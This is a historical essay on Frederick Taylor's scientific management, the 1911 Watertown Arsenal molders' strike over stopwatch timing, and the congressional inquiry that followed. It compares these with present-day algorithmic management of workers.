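# Algorithmic workplace management and the backlash against the efficiency movement

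## How work came to be timed, and how software manages it now

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do work that human managers used to do: handing out tasks, setting the pace, checking, scoring, rewarding and punishing. Warehouses, ride-hailing companies, call centres and offices all use it. One ancestor is scientific management, or Taylorism, a system of timing and planning other people's work that the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1856–1915) developed from the early 1880s. In the 1910s a wider campaign, the efficiency movement, tried to extend his methods beyond the factory to government, universities and housekeeping. Many workers resisted by striking, holding back output and gaming the rates, and in 1915 Congress stopped the army and navy from spending money on stopwatch timing. The dispute was largely about who sets the standard for a day's work and who may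 check it, and much the same dispute has returned with algorithmic management.

### The problem Taylor set himself

Taylor joined the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia in 1878 as a day labourer, ran a lathe, and then became gang boss over the other lathe hands. The shop paid by the piece. By his own account in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the men had agreed how fast each job should go, at about a third of what he considered a good day's work. They told every newcomer the figure and drove out anyone who exceeded it. Taylor spent some three years trying to break the agreement by firing men, cutting piece rates and training inexperienced men. The men pressured anyone who sped up, and machines began to break, apparently by accident. Output rose, and in many cases doubled, but he found the life hardly worth living. When friends in the shop asked him privately whether they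 ought to work faster, he told them that in their place he would resist too.

He called the deliberate slowness "soldiering". He attributed some of it to a natural tendency to take things easy, but he thought the greater evil was systematic soldiering, which was calculated. Employers had in mind a sum that a man of a given class ought to earn in a day. If a piece worker produced much more than usual and earned more than that sum, his employer noticed and cut the price per piece. The worker and everyone who followed him in the job then had to work harder for the old pay. Economists now call this the ratchet effect, and workers who understood it hid how fast they could work.

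Drury (1915), who taught economics at Ohio State University, mentioned in *Scientific Management* an employer who boasted of cutting the piece rate for a single job five times. Drury thought rate-cutting had causes besides meanness. Whoever set the rate for a new job had to guess how long it would take, and nearly always guessed too high. Workers then found quicker ways to do it, and their earnings rose to levels that no employer could keep paying if his competitors paid less.

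In *Shop Management*, first read to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1903, Taylor (1911) concluded that the main trouble was ignorance. Employers and foremen did not know how long jobs should take. If they did, they could set the right price at the outset and never have to cut it, and the men would have nothing left to hide. Taylor's whole system depends on this inference, which has a gap. Accurate timing prevents the mistaken price that leads to a cut, but it does not stop an employer from cutting anyway. The historian Nelson (1995), in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940*, found that many managers could not resist using time study for short-term cost cutting, and that workers' suspicion of it often proved right.

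### From the stopwatch to the planning office

In 1883 Taylor, by then foreman of the machine shop, began to time work with a stopwatch. His method, time study, starts by splitting a job into its simplest movements. To plane a piece of cast iron, for instance, a man lifts it onto the table, levels it, bolts it down, and, after the machine has cut it, unbolts it and takes it off. The observer times each movement, adds up the times, and increases the total by a percentage to allow for rest and unavoidable delay. The result is the standard time for the job.

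The allowance is the least certain number in the procedure, as Taylor's example of digging with a wheelbarrow shows. The observer times a man filling the barrow, setting off, wheeling it full, tipping it, coming back empty and picking up the shovel again. He then subtracts the sum of these times from the longer average time per barrow over the whole stretch of work. The difference, about 27 per cent in this example, is recorded as rest and other necessary delays. But it is only the time the man did not spend on the listed movements, and timing him cannot show whether he needed all of it, or needed more.

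Timing the elements of a job rather than the whole job let the office set standards for work that nobody had yet done, because the same movements turn up in hundreds of jobs and the office could keep their times on file. Henry Gantt, one of Taylor's earliest colleagues, reported a month in which one shop set 92 per cent of its new tasks from office records alone. Timing the elements also made cheating harder. A workman timed on a whole job could pad it with extra motions, and Drury judged that this padding was what Taylor most wanted to defeat.

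Somebody still had to decide how demanding the standard should be. Taylor preferred to time only "first-class" men working at their best, and he admitted that choosing a point between their speed and the average man's was among the hardest parts of the job. He advised basing the choice on the local labour market, aiming for the top in Philadelphia, where good men were plentiful, and perhaps lower in a small country town. The standard was therefore partly a measurement and partly a judgement of what the employer could get. Taylor wrote that he disliked spying on workmen, but he recommended a notebook with a stopwatch hidden in its cover for cases where honesty "would only result in a row".

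Once the time was settled, a clerk wrote an instruction card listing the drawing, the tools, where to start each cut and how deep to make it, the machine's speed, and the time allowed for each operation. One of Taylor's sample cards gives 65 minutes as the proper time for a job and 108 minutes as the time that would still earn a bonus on the first attempt.

Managers used pay to enforce the card. Taylor's scheme, the differential rate, began at Midvale with a steel forging. The men had been getting 50 cents apiece and typically made five a day, for $2.50. The new price was 35 cents if a man turned out ten or more in a day and 25 cents if he turned out fewer. Ten pieces earned him $3.50, while nine earned him $2.25, less than he used to get for five. The company's cost per piece, counting the machine, fell from $1.17 to 69 cents. Output doubled, wages rose by 40 per cent, and the price for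 each piece fell by almost a third, which Drury called a general cut with a penalty for those who refused it. Gantt's gentler plan paid the ordinary day's wage regardless and added a bonus for completing the task. Most of Taylor's followers came to prefer bonuses, and the army's arsenal at Watertown, Massachusetts, had its own formula.

The last step was to move planning from the workers to the office. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," Taylor wrote, and he gave it to a planning department that laid out every man's work at least a day ahead. He wanted to replace the single foreman with eight specialised bosses, four of them in the planning room. One clerk set the order of jobs, another issued instruction cards, and a third collected times and costs. The fourth, a "shop disciplinarian", dealt with lateness and disobedience and made sure the office had a record of each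 man's virtues and defects. Taylor knew the objection that this would dwarf the workman, which later critics call deskilling. He answered that a labourer with a good card could now do much of a machinist's work, while the machinist could move up to a harder class of work or become one of the new foremen. That might hold for the individuals who moved up, but it left open what would happen to a trade once the planning department held its knowledge.

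### The railroad case that made it famous

For almost thirty years, few people outside engineering had heard of any of this. In the summer of 1910, the railroads of the north-eastern United States asked for higher freight rates, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, opened hearings. The railroads argued that wages had risen by 5 to 8 per cent that spring and that they had practically no savings left to make. Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer acting for the shippers, replied that they could both pay higher wages and cut their costs if they managed the work properly.

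Brandeis had learned of the system from a client, a shoe manufacturer. It had no settled name, so in October 1910 he met Gantt and a few others at Gantt's apartment to agree on one. They chose "scientific management" over "Taylor System", "Shop Management" and "Efficiency", as a name meant to describe the system and catch the imagination. Brandeis's witnesses began testifying on 21 November and described workers who produced two or three times their former output.

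The claim that caught on, that the railroads could save a million dollars a day, came from Harrington Emerson, a consultant who had reorganised repair shops for the Santa Fe railway. Brandeis (1911) reprinted his explanation in *Scientific Management and Railroads*. Emerson took the railroads' 1908 labour bill of about $1,035 million, estimated the inefficiency of each class of labour from his general experience of American shops, and calculated a waste of roughly $240 million. Adding materials took the total past $300 million a year. He said three other methods gave results within $30 or $40 million of one another. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because at least two of the four methods relied on Emerson's own judgement of how efficient each kind of work was.

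The commission refused the increase, mainly because the railroads' earnings were already ample. It dismissed scientific management in two short paragraphs as an experiment that nobody had shown to suit railroads. The press took more interest. Drury counted 7 periodical articles on efficiency in 1909, 15 in 1910 (6 of them in December) and 59 in 1911. By March 1912 New York had an Efficiency Society, whose founders meant to apply the principles to every department of life.

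The number of people who worked under the system remained small. Drury reported a common estimate of 50,000 in 1915, and the movement's leaders thought they had reshaped less than a tenth of one per cent of American industry. Taylor had recently raised his estimate to between 150,000 and 200,000, while calling all such numbers pure guesses. C. Bertrand Thompson, a Harvard instructor who spent parts of three years visiting plants, made the most careful count. He knew of 140 applications, covering about 43,000 factory workers and 20,000 in transport.

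Even those totals overstate how many people were timed at work. According to Nelson, in a third of the factories that Taylor's associates reorganised between 1901 and 1915, the consultants caused so much controversy that they never carried out time studies, and at least half of the employees in the industrial companies were more or less onlookers. Most of the gains came from removing delays, improving communication and offering incentive pay, not from new ways of doing the work.

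### The manager's tasks in software

Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, define algorithmic management as the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence, to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally did. Their OECD survey of employers divided the field into fifteen tasks, from allocating schedules to penalising poor performance. These tasks fall into six kinds of work, each of which had a counterpart in Taylor's shops.

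| Manager's task | In Taylor's shop | In software, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning | A route clerk lists which machine gets which job | An app picks the courier for an order |
| Directing | An instruction card gives tools, steps and times | A hand scanner displays the next shelf to visit |
| Monitoring | The workman fills in a time ticket for each job | A program logs the seconds between two scans |
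| Evaluating | The office compares the day's output with the task | A program scores a telephone call |
| Rewarding | A man who completes the task earns a bonus | A program adds a bonus after a set number of trips |
| Sanctioning | A man who falls short drops to the lower rate | A program suspends a driver whose ratings fall |

Researchers disagree about what counts as algorithmic management. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* includes software that only collects data about workers, which helps to explain why 90 per cent of American managers in its survey reported at least one algorithmic management tool. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, treat monitoring separately and use the term only for software that directs or evaluates workers.

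These tasks do not seem to be equally hard on workers. In their survey of 70,316 people across the European Union, workers whose location the employer tracked and whose tasks software directed reported more stress and less autonomy. Workers whose computer activity was monitored and scored showed no significant harm. Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe*, likewise found that intense work and lost discretion were most strongly linked to software that regulated the task and its pace, the part of the system closest to Taylor's instruction card. These are correlations, and employers may put such software into jobs that were already hard.

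Software measures work more often than observers with stopwatches did. Sanford Thompson, Taylor's collaborator, took six years to time eight building trades and made every observation himself. Timing took so much work that an observer came, set a standard and left. Taylor's shops did keep daily records, but the workmen wrote them themselves, job by job. A phone or scanner also records what happens between jobs, without anyone having to decide to measure it. Three-quarters of the online platform workers surveyed by the EU agency Eurofound reported constant time tracking, according to its *Algorithmic control*. Pauses that the 27 per cent allowance would once have covered now appear in the record.

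The rule behind a software score can also be harder to find. Taylor's card gave the time in writing, and a foreman could read it as easily as the workman. With software, the supervisor may not know why a worker scored badly. In an OECD survey, 27 per cent of managers who use these tools said they had seen problems with following the logic of the decisions. The men at Midvale could not easily have checked how the office arrived at its allowances either, but they could argue with a person who knew.

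Taylor meant a rate to stay fixed until the tools or the process changed, and changing it took someone who had to make the decision and could be blamed for it. A program that sets targets from recent output can revise them every week without anyone making a decision, if the employer has it built that way. Where it does, a worker who speeds up raises the target for himself and his colleagues, so he has the same reason to work slowly as the Midvale machinist had.

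### What the old cases can settle

Taylor claimed in 1911 that men working under his system had never gone on strike. Nelson names strikes at the Watertown Arsenal, the clothing maker Joseph & Feiss and the American Locomotive company, all in plants where managers had brought in the new methods. These few cases are enough to refute a universal claim like Taylor's, and they also count against the claim, still made today, that accurate measurement by itself ends conflict over pace. Old cases can also show why workers behave as they do. If people hide how fast they can work when speed lowers their pay, the cause is the pay rule, not the stopwatch, so similar behavior should be expected wherever software applies the same rule.

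They are much less useful for estimating how often trouble occurs or how bad it gets. The plants were few, and the fullest records tend to come from those where something went wrong. Many of the witnesses were also selling something. Taylor's most famous story is about a labourer he called Schmidt, who went from loading twelve and a half tons of pig iron a day to forty-seven and a half for 60 per cent more pay. Nelson calls the story largely apocryphal. Taylor's books were a poor guide to most American factories in 1915, and a software vendor's brochure deserves the same caution.

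The setting has changed too. The Midvale men shared a shop, agreed on a pace and could make life unpleasant for whoever broke it. A courier may never meet the others who work for the same app, and the app times every trip. The old kind of soldiering may well be impossible under those conditions, or it may survive in forms Taylor would not have recognised. Finding out which requires evidence from present-day workplaces.

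## The stopwatch and the strike at Watertown Arsenal

The Watertown Arsenal, outside Boston, made carriages for the guns that defended the American coast. Because the army owned it, its managers had to report their results to the government, so official figures exist. In the summer of 1911, its molders were timed with a stopwatch for the first time, and they went on strike the next day. In *Scientific management in action*, a history of the case first published in 1960, Aitken (1985) faulted the promoters of Taylor's system for ignoring the emotional side of work. The molders are a good test of that judgement because the new pay scheme could raise their wages but not lower them.

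### Two years of preparation

General William Crozier, the army's Chief of Ordnance, ran its weapons production and had known Taylor for years. On 14 June 1909 Carl Barth, one of Taylor's closest associates, began installing Taylor's system at Watertown for Crozier. The arsenal then had about 400 men on plain day wages, according to *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (Westlander, 2020), a Swedish essay that draws on two biographies of Taylor. A gun carriage had hundreds of components, and little of the work was repetitive. The men lost a good deal of time collecting the right tools and materials before starting a job.

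Barth spent his first two years or so on the machinery and paperwork, not the stopwatch, while the managers learned the system and bought modern tools. *Aitken Response* (Unger 2005), a student paper on Aitken's book, describes how much the office now recorded. Clerks tracked each piece of material from order to machine to finished part, along with the belts that drove the machines and the age of the cutting tools. The shop filled up with job cards, bills of materials and route sheets.

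The arsenal offered its first bonus in May 1911. Dwight Merrick, whom Taylor had trained, timed the work, starting in the machine shop, where nobody protested. Crozier did not expect trouble elsewhere because he thought the men valued their jobs too much to strike. They had an eight-hour day, seven full holidays and thirteen half-days, thirteen days of paid leave and generous compensation if they became unfit for work.

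### Twenty-four minutes for a pommel

Merrick went next to the foundry, where molders packed sand around a pattern to make a hollow for the molten metal, working by hand and by judgement. He timed Hendry, a molder with twenty years in the trade, making a casting called a pommel. Hendry disliked having someone stand over him and said he could not do his job properly that way. Merrick concluded that a pommel should take 24 minutes.

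The arsenal turned these times into pay by a formula that Drury set out. The office added two-thirds to the timed minutes to get the man's allowance, and he earned half a minute's extra pay for every minute he saved from it. A job timed at 30 minutes had an allowance of 50, so a man who finished it in 30 saved 20 minutes and earned 10 minutes' extra pay, a third more than his day rate. If he took longer than the allowance, he still got his ordinary day's wage. This was much gentler than Taylor's differential rate at Midvale, under which a man who fell just short of the task earned less than before.

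For Hendry the formula gave an allowance of 40 minutes, and he complained that 40 was too little. A superior came over and agreed to raise it to 50, which was what Hendry had been taking before Merrick arrived. Meanwhile a workmate had secretly timed him too, and made it 44 minutes. The choice among these numbers decided whether Hendry had any bonus to earn:

| Time per pommel | Extra pay if the allowance is 40 minutes | Extra pay if the allowance is 50 minutes |
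|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes (Merrick's figure) | 8 minutes, or 33 per cent | 13 minutes, or 54 per cent |
| 44 minutes (the workmate's figure) | None | 3 minutes, or 7 per cent |
| 50 minutes (Hendry's earlier time) | None | None |

The 24 and the 44 do not strictly contradict each other, because Merrick was estimating how long the job ought to take and the workmate was recording how long it took. But the size of the gap convinced the other molders that Merrick, who had never been a molder, did not know foundry work. Another experienced man accused him of making untrue statements and refused to let him watch.

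Twenty-four molders then wrote to the head of the arsenal. They said that conditions in the foundry had been unsatisfactory for a week or more and that the stopwatch was "the limit of our endurance". They called it "humiliating to us" and "un-American in principle", and asked him to end its use at once.

The next day Merrick quarrelled with the man who had refused. The arsenal dismissed the man, and the other molders walked out with him. When their strike committee came to the gates the following day, guards marched the members to the commandant's office, where soldiers stood outside. The managers would not let the strikers go to their lockers, but packed their work clothes into boxes and threw the boxes into the yard. One molder said later that they were "self-respecting, law-abiding citizens" who needed no escort. The walkout was front-page news in Boston. The men were back at work within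 a week.

### General Crozier's figures

The installation continued after the strike. By May 1913 the machine shop did 45 per cent of its work on bonus, though the share was as low as 5 per cent in some other departments. That month, 210 of the arsenal's 600 employees spent at least part of their time on bonus jobs. Three-fifths of those on bonus work were machinists, so the published results mostly describe men who had accepted stopwatch timing in 1911.

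In his report for the year to June 1912, Crozier put the savings at $49,000 and estimated that they would have been $100,000 if the whole year had gone as May and June did. His officers compared the job cards for about sixty jobs that men had done both on the old day wage and on bonus. Output per man on bonus was on average about two and a half times the day-wage level. In a memorandum of September 1913 he added that machinists on bonus jobs earned on average 24 per cent above their day rate, and that fewer than 4 per cent of them got no bonus. The arsenal had discharged nobody for missing the bonus or because of the system in general.

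One can work out the machinists' speed from the formula. A man who earned 24 per cent on a job timed at 30 minutes had taken about 34. More of them earned between 30 and 35 per cent than fell in any other band, and earning that much meant working at almost exactly the timed pace. This counts in the system's favour, since it suggests that ordinary machinists could reach the standards, but averages of this kind would look the same if the men had settled on a speed that would satisfy the office without prompting it to time the job again.

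Crozier had chosen the system, and his department compiled the evidence for it. The U.S. Army Military History Institute's *Watertown Arsenal, Massachusetts* (2010) lists a 92-page government print from 1913 on the Taylor system there, credited to the Chief of Ordnance. The bonus figures in the Ordnance Department's *Taylor system of shop management at Watertown Arsenal* (1915) were an appendix to a report. According to Unger, the workers brought in their own analyst to support their complaints.

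Some of the savings look doubtful. Crozier thought the best proof of them was that he had cut the following year's estimates by more than $240,000, but an estimate can also fall because the earlier one was too high. Acquisition Talk's *Lessons from scientific management of US Army arsenals* (2021), a blog post about defence purchasing, quotes Aitken on the fall in material costs. He compared it to guessing that a man is six feet two, measuring him at five feet eight, and calling the difference a reduction. He found no evidence that the arsenal got more output from a dollar's worth of raw material. Crozier also counted as savings $122,000 worth of stores that the arsenal no longer needed to hold, but it could use up surplus stock only once.

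The new clerks and planners also cost money. Aitken found that overhead rose by at least 10 per cent, though lower direct costs may have offset this. He found it hard to say whether the arsenal as a whole ran better or more cheaply than before. Comparing job cards cannot answer that question, because a machinist's card does not include a planner's salary.

The two-and-a-half-fold rise in output is more solid, but it can't be credited to the stopwatch alone. The sixty jobs were all repeated ones, which are the easiest to improve, and most of the plant's work was not repeated. The times on the old cards probably also included looking for tools and materials, which the new tool room, stores and routing had since cut. Drury warned of another complication, common to every machine shop of the period, which was that the consultants also brought in high-speed steel, which keeps its edge at cutting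 speeds that ruin ordinary tools. J. M. Dodge of the Link-Belt Company, which had adopted both the steel and the consultants' methods, credited its doubled productivity to the two together without separating their effects. Crozier's figures for Watertown don't separate them either. Part of the gain must also have come from the change in pay, since a man on a flat day wage had little reason to hurry, but the figures don't show how much.

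### Why the offer of more money failed

The molders who struck in 1911 had not yet received any extra pay, and they were turning down a raise. Their letter explains why only in part, because it does not mention money. Their main complaint was about dignity. During the strike, the arsenal turned its recreation room into a hearing room, where the men described what it was like to be observed. "Every time I turn I find a man with a watch watching me," one said, adding that it made him so nervous he would not know what he was doing.

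Drury thought it would be trifling to object to the watch itself, since no athlete feels humiliated when someone times his run. But an athlete has chosen to race, and nobody will use his best time to decide what he must do every day afterwards. Drury partly conceded this when he said it was the purpose of time study that workers found odious. The molders do not seem to have objected to measurement in principle, since one of them had used a watch to check Merrick's result.

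Fear of a later rate cut is harder to document at Watertown, though anyone who had done piece work ordinarily expected one. The closest contemporary evidence is a complaint about pace. According to a newspaper item, *Management of Arsenals*, a delegation from the army's arsenals called one January on Henry Stimson, Secretary of War from 1911 to 1913, to object to "speeding up". Stimson replied that the department had no intention of speeding anyone up. The men seemed satisfied but made an appointment to see him again the next week.

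They had reason to come back, because the allowance depended on the timed minutes and the formula did not stop the office from timing a job again once a man had shown what he could do. Even without a second timing, the bonus worked like a cut in price. At his old speed Hendry cost the arsenal 50 minutes' wages for each pommel. At Merrick's speed and allowance he would have cost it 32 (24 for the work and 8 for the bonus), which is 36 per cent less. He would have made slightly more than twice as many pommels for a third more pay. Whether that was a fair division depends on how much harder he would have had to work, which nobody measured.

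The men also had no part in setting the standard. They complained about how Merrick fixed the time for rest, and about his counting the work of stand-ins in a man's standard time. They said he ignored dangerous steps that a careful man takes slowly. These were objections that a molder could have raised and a time-study man could have answered, if the arsenal had given them a way to do it. All Hendry had was an appeal to a superior, who raised the allowance by a quarter on the spot. The concession helped Hendry, but it also told the others that the figure was negotiable and that the office had no particular reason for 40. (Whether a stopwatch can produce a correct time at all is a further question, which a federal inquiry took up a few years later.)

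Crozier believed that time study ought to make bargaining easier. Once the time for a job was settled, he argued, the two sides could negotiate the pay for it, and the men would be in a much better position than before. That would have improved on the day wage, but the office alone would still have set the times, which were what the molders were disputing.

### The petitions of 1913

Two years after the strike, opposition seemed to have spread to the whole arsenal. On 17 June 1913 a majority of the employees asked the War Department to abandon the "Taylor" or "stop-watch" system. On 21 June their union representatives filed a separate petition, whose complaints included that most of the men were failing in health.

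Crozier answered the complaints at length in September. He reported that arsenal officials had questioned a number of men about their health, and none said the work had harmed him. He added that a machinist spends much of a job watching while the machine cuts under power. For ten jobs taken at random, he gave the share of the total time spent this way. Nine of the figures are between 35 and 80 per cent, and the tenth appears as 5.75, which Drury marked as a probable misprint.

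This is a reasonable argument about machinists, and it fits how calmly they accepted the stopwatch in 1911. It does not apply to molders, who worked by hand. The men's answers are weak evidence because their questioner represented the employer whose system they would have been criticising. The unions, however, do not appear to have presented a worker whose health had failed.

Drury doubted that the petitions reflected what most of the men thought. Some of his evidence comes from Senator Weeks, who lived three miles from the arsenal and brought letters to a Senate debate in February 1915. Weeks had once received a great many complaints about the system, but for the past year they had come only from outside labour organisations. One employee wrote to him that 349 people had signed the petition, but that without those who had not read it or had signed to be agreeable, only the people who drew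 it up would be left. The lawyer whom the petitioners had engaged in 1913 also wrote, on 12 February 1915, that he had found the workmen were against the bill to abolish time study and bonuses in government shops.

The lawyer's letter is the most striking, since he had every reason to think the opposite. It also shows that the majority of 1913 was not settled by 1915. But in 1913 the men were asking the arsenal to stop timing them, while in 1915 Congress was about to take away the bonus too. A machinist used to earning 24 per cent extra could oppose that bill without having come to like being timed. The letter-writers had also chosen to write to a senator, and it is impossible to say how many of their workmates they spoke for.

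In January 1915 several hundred employees of the Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia, which had adopted parts of the system, petitioned to keep it. Drury thought that someone above or outside the workforce had almost certainly prompted both this petition and the one against the system, although he found little proof that the Frankford men had signed under pressure. He concluded that the labour leaders strenuously opposed the system, that there was no certain evidence of a prevailing feeling against it among the employees, and that some of them were enthusiastic about it.

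Only 210 people did any bonus work in May 1913, and 349 signed the petition a month later, so at least 139 signers had not earned a bonus in May. They were objecting to something they expected or had seen happen to others. About 250 employees did not sign, so it is possible that no bonus earner signed. The petition is therefore poor evidence of whether the men with higher pay liked or disliked the system.

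### What caused the walkout

When Barth told Taylor about the strike, he reminded him that he could no longer say his system had never caused one. Taylor answered that he was extremely sorry and that the arsenal had not prepared well enough. His explanation has some merit. The machine shop had gone through two years of reorganisation before anyone timed the work, and the machinists let Merrick time them. The foundry, where the men liked their somewhat disorderly way of working, reacted within a day. Timing a job before the tools and materials are in order also gives a poor standard, because the disorder affects the measured time.

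Better preparation would not have met most of the molders' objections, however. In a tidier foundry, the observer would still never have made a mold, and the men still could not have questioned the standard except by complaining to a superior. Blaming poor preparation was also convenient for Taylor, because it left his method untouched. The comparison with the machine shop is confounded by the nature of the work, since a machinist whose lathe is cutting under power has less to fear from a stopwatch than a man whose own hands set the pace.

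Crozier suspected that outside agitation had influenced the Watertown foundry workers. In December 1910 a board of arsenal commanders had met at Watertown and recommended the system for the other arsenals, and in the spring of 1911 the army began introducing it at the Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois. The employees there attacked it, with help from Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, and James O'Connell, head of the machinists' union. They obtained a hearing before the House labour committee, and O'Connell sent out a circular that Drury called alarmist.

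The dates fit, and the molders may well have read the newspapers. But O'Connell's union was for machinists, and the Watertown machinists had stayed at work. The molders belonged to another union, and Westlander reports that they had not told its Boston branch they were going out. None of them had really wanted to strike. The editor of the molders' union journal came to Watertown only after the strike had begun. The union then took the story to its congressmen and to the national federation, and its president urged the men to stay at work, record what happened and prepare their case. On 21 August the House set up the special committee whose hearings fill the three volumes of the House of Representatives' *The Taylor and other systems of shop management*. National organisation is a much better explanation for how a walkout of less than a week reached Washington than for why the molders walked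 out.

That leaves the method as a possible cause. Aitken rejected the view that the walkout was a revolt against Taylorism as a whole. The machine shop supports his view, as does the molders' letter, which was about one man with a stopwatch. Unger suggests that the trouble was partly Merrick's position. The foundry had officers, and it had foremen who had been good molders. Merrick was neither, yet his figure would decide a molder's bonus. A combination of causes probably brought the men out. They were skilled and already had a week of grievances when a stranger judged their work and, they believed, got it badly wrong. Even then they only wrote a letter at first, and walked out the next day after the arsenal dismissed the molder who had refused to be timed.

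## Congress investigates the stopwatch and forbids its use

The Watertown molders worked for the government, so they could take their complaint to Congress, which funded the arsenal. Between October 1911 and February 1912, a committee of three congressmen heard evidence about Taylor's system, including more than twelve hours of testimony from Taylor himself. Their report was cautious, but three years later Congress barred the army and navy from paying for stopwatch timing or bonuses. During the hearings, the committee's chairman repeatedly asked Taylor who decides when a worker and a manager disagree about a fair day's work.

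### Three congressmen

House Resolution 90 of 21 August 1911 directed a special committee to find out whether the Taylor system and others like it suited government works, and how they affected labour costs and employees' health and pay. The chairman, William B. Wilson, was a Pennsylvania Democrat and former secretary of the United Mine Workers. He already chaired the House labour committee and had steered the resolution through against considerable opposition. The committee also included William C. Redfield, a New York Democrat and manufacturer who knew the subject well, and John Q. Tilson, a Republican who served more or less as a mediator.

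The inquiry was hardly neutral in origin, since a former union official led the call for it and then ran it. But the other two members restrained him, as Taylor found when he was questioned.

John R. O'Leary, who spoke for the molders, was the first witness, on the afternoon of 4 October. Taylor began testifying on 25 January 1912. Wilson let him speak freely for two days. The committee then questioned him on 27 January and again on 30 January, when it sat through the afternoon and resumed at eight in the evening. *F. W. テイラーと二つの公聴会証言* (廣瀬 [Hirose], 2014), a Japanese study of Taylor's appearances before two federal inquiries, follows the questioning almost page by page.

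### Taylor on harmony

Taylor began by saying that workers believed going slowly was good for them because higher output would put their mates out of work, and that the usual ways of managing gave them reason to hold back. He offered scientific management as the cure, and said it consisted of a "great mental revolution" among both employers and workers, not of stopwatches, cards and bonuses. The two sides had always quarrelled over how to divide the surplus, meaning the money left for wages and profits once a business has paid its other costs. If they worked together to enlarge it, he thought, they would have little reason to quarrel. Both sides also had to accept careful investigation in place of personal opinion. Without these changes of mind, he said, scientific management did not exist.

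This definition made the system very hard to criticise. Wilson asked how workers could protect themselves if an employer used it badly. Taylor admitted that an employer could misuse what he called the mechanism, such as timing, but said it would then no longer be scientific management. That followed from his definition, but it would not have helped a molder being timed. In April 1914 Taylor told a second federal inquiry, the Commission on Industrial Relations, that he had never known men working under scientific management to strike. He could say this after Watertown only by treating the foundry as a place the system had not really reached.

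Wilson also doubted that employers would change their minds in the way Taylor described. *Frederick W. Taylor*, the authorised biography (Copley, 1923), opens with one of their exchanges. Wilson asked whether a system adopted for higher profits would lead employers to enforce the golden rule voluntarily and at once. Taylor replied, "If they had any sense, they would." Wilson objected that a rule has little force if the only person who can enforce it can also break it.

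### Who decides

On the afternoon of 30 January, Wilson asked how much of the extra output came from better organisation and how much from making men work faster. Taylor said it came only from cutting out wasted motion and soldiering, not from "speeding up". Wilson then asked who would decide whether a man was soldiering and how much physical effort he should put in.

Taylor answered that an employer who demanded something unreasonable would fail, that nearly all the people who set the tasks had been workmen themselves, and that any worker who felt unfairly treated could tell the management, which would investigate carefully. The last two answers had been tested at Watertown. Merrick had never been a molder. Hendry's appeal succeeded, but it went to a man who worked for the arsenal.

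Wilson asked whether the system essentially meant that a shop had one ruler, whose orders the workers' organisation could not interfere with. Taylor agreed that he could not allow interference, but said he would seek cooperation by every possible means. Wilson suggested that this kind of cooperation meant obedience.

Taylor then said he had never opposed collective bargaining, but that there had been no need for it under scientific management. He said workers were as free as managers to join in the experiments that fixed a fair day's work, and that if the results did not satisfy both sides, there was no scientific management. Wilson said no employer had the right to decide alone how much a man should do. If anyone other than the man himself was to decide, the employer and all the man's fellow workers should settle it in consultation.

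The two positions were closer than they sounded, since both men said that workers should help set the standard. They differed over whether the workers' part depended on the employer's good will. Wilson's last question was whether Taylor knew of any plant that had scientific management and also bargained collectively, and Taylor could not think of one. Drury later mentioned a unionised printing works where J. H. Williams had introduced some features of the system, so the combination was possible, but Taylor evidently did not count it as an example.

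### Discipline and the "first-class" man

Taylor often wrote in his books that the system needed "first-class" men. Wilson wanted to know whether that meant everyone else would be thrown out. When Taylor asked to define the term before answering, Wilson refused several times, until Redfield and Tilson both told him Taylor was right.

According to Hirose, Taylor explained that a first-class man was suited to a particular kind of work and willing to do it. Second-class men were either unsuited to the work or able but unwilling to do it. Managers would patiently train and encourage the unwilling ones, some of whom had become foremen. Those who still would not work had to leave. Taylor insisted that everyone else could be first-class at something.

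Wilson was asking about the man who was willing but too slow at his present trade. Taylor's answer was weak because it assumed that the right job existed and was vacant. He supported it with his own observation that a good workman in the United States was hardly ever out of work for as long as five days. On 27 January Wilson had said that any improvement that lets fewer people make the same product benefits the public but burdens the workers until things readjust, and had pressed Taylor on what scientific management had done for them in the meantime. Taylor replied that the managers studied each man and trained him for the work that suited him best. That might help those who stayed, but it did nothing for those the shop no longer needed.

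Redfield raised the molders' complaint that the stopwatch was un-American and insulting and got on their nerves. Taylor doubted that nerves had much to do with it. He said the men did not want their employer to know how long the work took, because then it would be harder to work slowly on purpose. He may have been partly right about the motive, but he had told the same committee that workers had understandable reasons for holding back. When Wilson objected that the watch was too inaccurate to base wages on, Taylor described how the timing was done but did not address the objection directly.

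### Finding the bonus by trial

Taylor could say that he had, in effect, consulted the workers on one matter, the size of the bonus. By his account, he tried several figures to find what the men would accept for the extra effort. Most of them gave up the scheme at 15 or 20 per cent above ordinary wages, nearly all stayed with it at 30 per cent, and all stayed at 35 per cent.

Drury replied that this was a scientific way of bargaining. The remark is fair to Taylor, because the men could refuse and the employer had to raise his offer until they accepted. But each man could only take or leave what he was offered, and the trial was designed to find the lowest figure that would keep him. If the faster pace doubled a man's output, he might accept a 30 per cent raise because it was better than nothing, while a union negotiating for the whole shop would have asked how the rest of the gain was to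 be divided. Taylor's testimony about enlarging the surplus did not address that question, and Wilson told him that distribution was the real problem, not production.

The experiment also helps explain the arsenal's formula, which paid a bonus of a third for working at the timed pace, between Taylor's 30 and 35 per cent.

### A cautious report and what followed

The committee's hearings ended on 12 February, and its seven-page report, Wilson's *Report* (1912), is dated 9 March. Drury described it as guarded approval of some features of the system and condemnation of others. It did not ask Congress to legislate. With a union man as chairman and a manufacturer among its members, the committee was perhaps unlikely to agree on more.

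From 1911 onwards, the annual conventions of the American Federation of Labor kept passing resolutions against the Taylor system. In 1912 members of Congress introduced a bill in each house to keep it out of government shops, and a machinists' lodge in Denver was among the petitioners for what the Congressional Record (1912) listed as "the anti-Taylor system bills". But the union journals gave the subject little space, and Hirose cites the historian Milton Nadworny's judgement that the conflict was fairly quiet for nearly two years after its outburst in 1911. The Watertown petitions of June 1913 continued the protest, and in 1914 the Commission on Industrial Relations began hearing evidence on the system.

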